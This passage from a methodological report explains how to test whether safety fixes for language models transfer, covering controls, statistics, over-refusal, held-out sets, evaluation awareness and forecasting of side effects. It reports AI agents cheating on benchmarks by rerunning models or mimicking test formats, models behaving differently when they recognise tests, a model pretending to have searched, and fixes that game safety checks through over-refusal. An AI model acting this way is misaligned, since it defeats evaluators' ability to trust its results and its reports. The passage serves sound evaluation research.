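This score is also flawed, because it can fall when a fix improves. Suppose the developer improves the translation fix so that it also closes 2% of the headroom on past-tense requests and loses nothing elsewhere. The score drops from 37.0 to 22.1 because the geometric mean now includes that small gain. The fix would have to close about 16% of the past-tense headroom for the score to return to 37.0. The score also treats a failure that got worse the same as one that didn't change, so Chen and colleagues separately reject any fix that significantly worsens a failure.

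A single score can help steer an automated search, but the developer should always publish the whole matrix. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports a preliminary test that measured seven aspects of a model's behaviour after harmful training. Two clearly shifted, but the overall score didn't move.

### Compare with more than the untrained model

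Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour regardless of what the examples contain. Kaplan trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. Even the copies trained only on correct advice refused fewer harmful requests than the original models, by 19 percentage points for Llama and 31 for Qwen with its reasoning switched off. The test had only 35 requests, and the Llama drop is about the smallest it could reliably detect. Because training on correct advice also seemed to lower refusals, Kaplan mainly compared models trained on harmful answers with models trained on correct answers to the same questions.

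A developer testing a fix needs a control, which is a copy of the original model trained on unrelated data that matches the fix's data in number of examples, length and format. Suppose the original model refuses 80% of some family of harmful requests, the control 65% and the fixed model 76%. The fixed model refuses 4 points less than the original but 11 points more than the control, so fine-tuning itself lowered refusals by 15 points and the content of the fix recovered 11 of them. The comparison with the control shows whether the fix transferred, while the comparison with the original model matters for deciding whether to release the fixed one.

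Another useful control is a copy trained directly on the neighbouring failure. If even that copy doesn't improve, the problem may be the model or the training method, and the lack of transfer means little. Clymer and colleagues built this into their measure:

transfer = (accuracy after training on other data − accuracy before training) / accuracy after training on the neighbour

This divides by the best accuracy the model is known to reach, whereas headroom closed assumes that a perfect score is possible.

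Training results also depend partly on chance, because a number called the random seed controls details such as the order of the examples. The developer should train each fix and each control with several seeds, because testing a single run on more prompts can't show how much runs differ. In Kaplan's study, pairs of runs with different seeds behaved much alike, but measurements of their activations differed by up to about 20% of the full effect. Three runs are enough for a rough idea of the spread.

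Kaplan also used a less demanding check that any developer could copy. Each model answered every question twice, and Kaplan compared the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. The true difference was zero, but 2 of 40 comparisons on the main set of questions looked significant, which is what chance should produce at the usual 5% level.

Finally, the fixed model and its controls should go through an open-ended behavioural audit, because the matrix contains only failures that someone thought of. An audit of this kind exposed the narrow honeypot training at Anthropic.

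### How many prompts each cell needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics for comparing two models. If a model fails on a proportion p of n independent prompts, the standard error, which measures the typical sampling error, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and for the difference between two models it is

SE of difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

With 200 prompts and rates near 50%, the standard error is 3.5 points for each model and 5.0 points for the difference between them. The 95% interval for the difference is therefore about plus or minus 10 points. If the starting score is 50%, 10 points is a fifth of the possible improvement, so a cell with no transfer could easily show −0.15 or +0.15.

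Real transfer is often smaller than this. If a fix improved its target by 24 points and a neighbour by 6, about the ratio in Hunter and colleagues' trait experiments, a test with 200 prompts would detect the neighbour's gain just over one time in five. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,100 prompts per model.

Some cells in the matrix may also appear to show transfer by chance. A four-by-four matrix has 12 cells off the diagonal. If nothing transferred and the cells were independent, at least one would still look significant at the 5% level in 46% of experiments. A surprising cell is a reason to repeat the measurement with new prompts.

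Some ways to gain precision take less work than writing more prompts. If both models answer the same prompts, the developer can compare their scores prompt by prompt. When the scores have a correlation of 0.5, this narrows the interval from 10 points to about 7. Asking each question several times also helps. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, the smallest difference a test could reliably detect fell from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 points with ten.

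Adding new wordings of the same requests improves precision much less than adding new requests. If a developer writes four wordings of each of 50 harmful requests and the model responds the same way to all four, the 200 prompts give only as much precision as 50 would, with an interval of about plus or minus 20 points. When Miller accounted for related questions on a reading test, the standard error tripled.

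When a cell shows no clear change, the developer should report how large a change the test could have missed. "No transfer detected" could mean that any effect was under 3 points or under 20 points, and only the first is evidence that the fix is narrow.

A better grader would reduce random error only slightly. In Kaplan's study, the automatic grader accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability, and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness. But graders can also differ systematically. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that conclusions about fine-tuning could change with the grader or the benchmark. The same grader should therefore score every cell, and a different one should rescore a sample.

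### How a test can mislead

Over-refusal can look like transfer across a whole set of attacks. As *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* notes, developers can make a model resist attacks by training it to recognise and reject their style, even when the request is harmless. Testing harmless requests in the same forms as the attacks exposes this problem. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), for example, paired its jailbreak tests with harmless prompts that either looked dangerous or imitated an attack.

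A limit on over-refusal doesn't remove the incentive to refuse, though. When Chen and colleagues' agents worked on ten failures together, the winning fix for the 32-billion-parameter model only just passed, with the lower end of its over-refusal interval exactly at the limit. A search that tries hundreds of fixes will tend to find ones that refuse as much as the check allows. The developer should report the refusal rate next to the safety score, even for fixes that pass.

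Capability checks can miss substantial damage. Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following with 200 to 300 questions each, and rejected a fix only if its 95% interval lay entirely below the untrained model's. All ten winning fixes from the main experiments passed, even though instruction-following fell in all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five. They passed because the check could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The loss is probably real, since a drop in all ten is as unlikely to be chance as the ten held-out improvements were.

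A better check would set the largest acceptable loss in advance, say 3 points, and pass a fix only if the confidence interval for the difference excludes any larger loss. Because the fix must now be shown to stay within that limit, a test with too few questions rejects good fixes instead of passing bad ones. A 3-point margin can require thousands of questions, and the check still can't detect losses in abilities it doesn't test.

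A held-out set is no longer held out once the developer uses it to choose the best fix. Suppose ten fixes are equally good and each is scored on 200 prompts, with rates near 50%. If their errors are independent, the best score will be about 5 percentage points too high on average. With 150 fixes, it will be about 9 points too high. Chen and colleagues chose which fix to audit by picking the one with the best held-out score among the leaders from their search. They acknowledge that the held-out benchmark was part of the selection for this purpose, and they treat the audit as the real test.

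Their agents also tried to exploit this kind of luck. A monitor confirmed 39 attempts at cheating among 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same model in the hope of a higher score, and one of the 26 reached the top three. Developers can avoid this problem by reserving a final test and running it only once, after they have chosen a fix. If they see a poor result, change the fix and run the same test again, the test has become part of the search, and they need a new one.

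Training data can also resemble the test without copying it. In the same study, ten of the confirmed attempts built training data in a benchmark's format, although none of these reached the top three. A developer can search for near-duplicates, have the test written by people who haven't seen the training data, and draw the test and training prompts from different datasets, as the consistency-training study did for its jailbreak tests. These measures catch shared wording more easily than shared structure. Two scenarios can have no sentence in common and still offer the model the same choice for the same reasons, and how much similarity is too much is a matter of judgement.

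A model's reasoning setting can also hide the effect of training. Kaplan tested whether models would decline resources or influence they didn't need. After training in which 75% of the answers were harmful, Qwen's rate of good answers with reasoning on was only 1.2 points below the control's, which was within the noise. With reasoning off, it was 30.4 points lower. Even 256 tokens of reasoning shrank the gap by about four fifths. Perhaps the training mostly changed how the model answered directly, because the examples contained no reasoning. If so, a fix trained on direct answers could look successful with reasoning off but do little with it on. Developers should test both settings, although this doubles the work and Kaplan's evidence comes from one small reasoning model.

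### Tests that a model recognises

Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with because a fix can change both the behaviour and the model's ability to recognise a test, as OpenAI's training against scheming did. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of a model that had scored near zero for misalignment but misbehaved more when researchers suppressed activations linked to recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested.

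A developer should at least measure how aware the untrained model, the control and the fixed model are of being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, counts how often a model mentions being tested and separately asks it to tell tests from real use. The case study adds that suspicion isn't always a problem, because a test still represents real use if the task also makes the model suspicious there.

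A model's high awareness of being tested also doesn't prove that its scores are wrong. Kaplan's questions looked very much like a test, but the change was no larger or smaller on the questions that looked most like one. In one condition, the model mentioned on 75% of the questions that it was being tested, and its behaviour didn't change. Measuring activations isn't enough to settle the matter, since they may respond to the format of a prompt.

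The most promising remedy is to build the test from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations from OpenAI's released models, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They also asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own behaviour came from tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. For the simulated conversations, all three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use.

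The method also predicted real behaviour fairly well. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half after release, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a standard set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, though, the simulation's estimates were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same, because many rates hardly changed.

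To use this for a transfer test, a developer would have the fixed model and the control continue the same conversations. The test would work best for neighbouring failures that are common in ordinary use. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of one million. Tool use is also difficult to simulate. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, and the simulation underestimated how often this happened by a factor of 21. Outside researchers also have no access to recent private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used an older public collection instead, the typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

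### Predicting side effects from the training data

A full matrix takes many training runs, so it would help to predict which failures will become more or less common. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions on whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures.

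They counted a rise only if it was statistically significant and also exceeded a floor:

floor = average drift + K × standard deviation of drift

The drift is how much fine-tuning the same model on six harmless sets of factual questions changed the failure. K was set for each model so that the change from harmless training would exceed the floor at most about 5% of the time. The same rule would suit a transfer matrix, because it separates the effect of a fix from changes that almost any fine-tuning would cause.

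Frontier models did little better than guessing when simply shown a sample of the data and asked for a forecast. A more structured method worked better. One AI system read the dataset and reported on its harmful patterns, and another rated how strongly the data pushed towards each failure. The highest of these ratings served as a measure of how broadly the data pushed towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combined that measure with the rating for the failure in question, how often that failure usually increases, and how often the target model already showed it.

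The researchers tested this method on held-out datasets and on five models more capable than those used to develop it. Given one case where a failure increased and one where it didn't, the method gave the first a higher probability about 80% of the time (an AUROC of 0.801). When they balanced the test so that half the cases were increases, it classified 69.7% correctly. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, was 0.134. Failures increased in 22% of the test cases, and always forecasting 22% would have scored about 0.173, so the method was moderately better than that baseline.

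The method is better at predicting whether a dataset will cause trouble than which failures it will affect. Its forecasts relied almost entirely on the rating of how broadly the data pushed towards misbehaviour. In a transfer matrix, it would mostly help identify the rows to worry about, and would be less useful for predicting individual cells. It also predicts only increases in failures, so it could help predict negative transfer but not whether a fix will reduce neighbouring failures.

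The researchers measured failures with multiple-choice questions and trained models only by supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. When they used the forecasts to remove risky examples from real training data, models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but an open-ended audit showed no clear benefit. Forecasts for one training method also may not hold for another. In Hunter and colleagues' comparison, the side effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had a correlation of only 0.42. A developer could still use such forecasts to decide which cells of the matrix to test with the most prompts, as long as they also test the cells that look safe.
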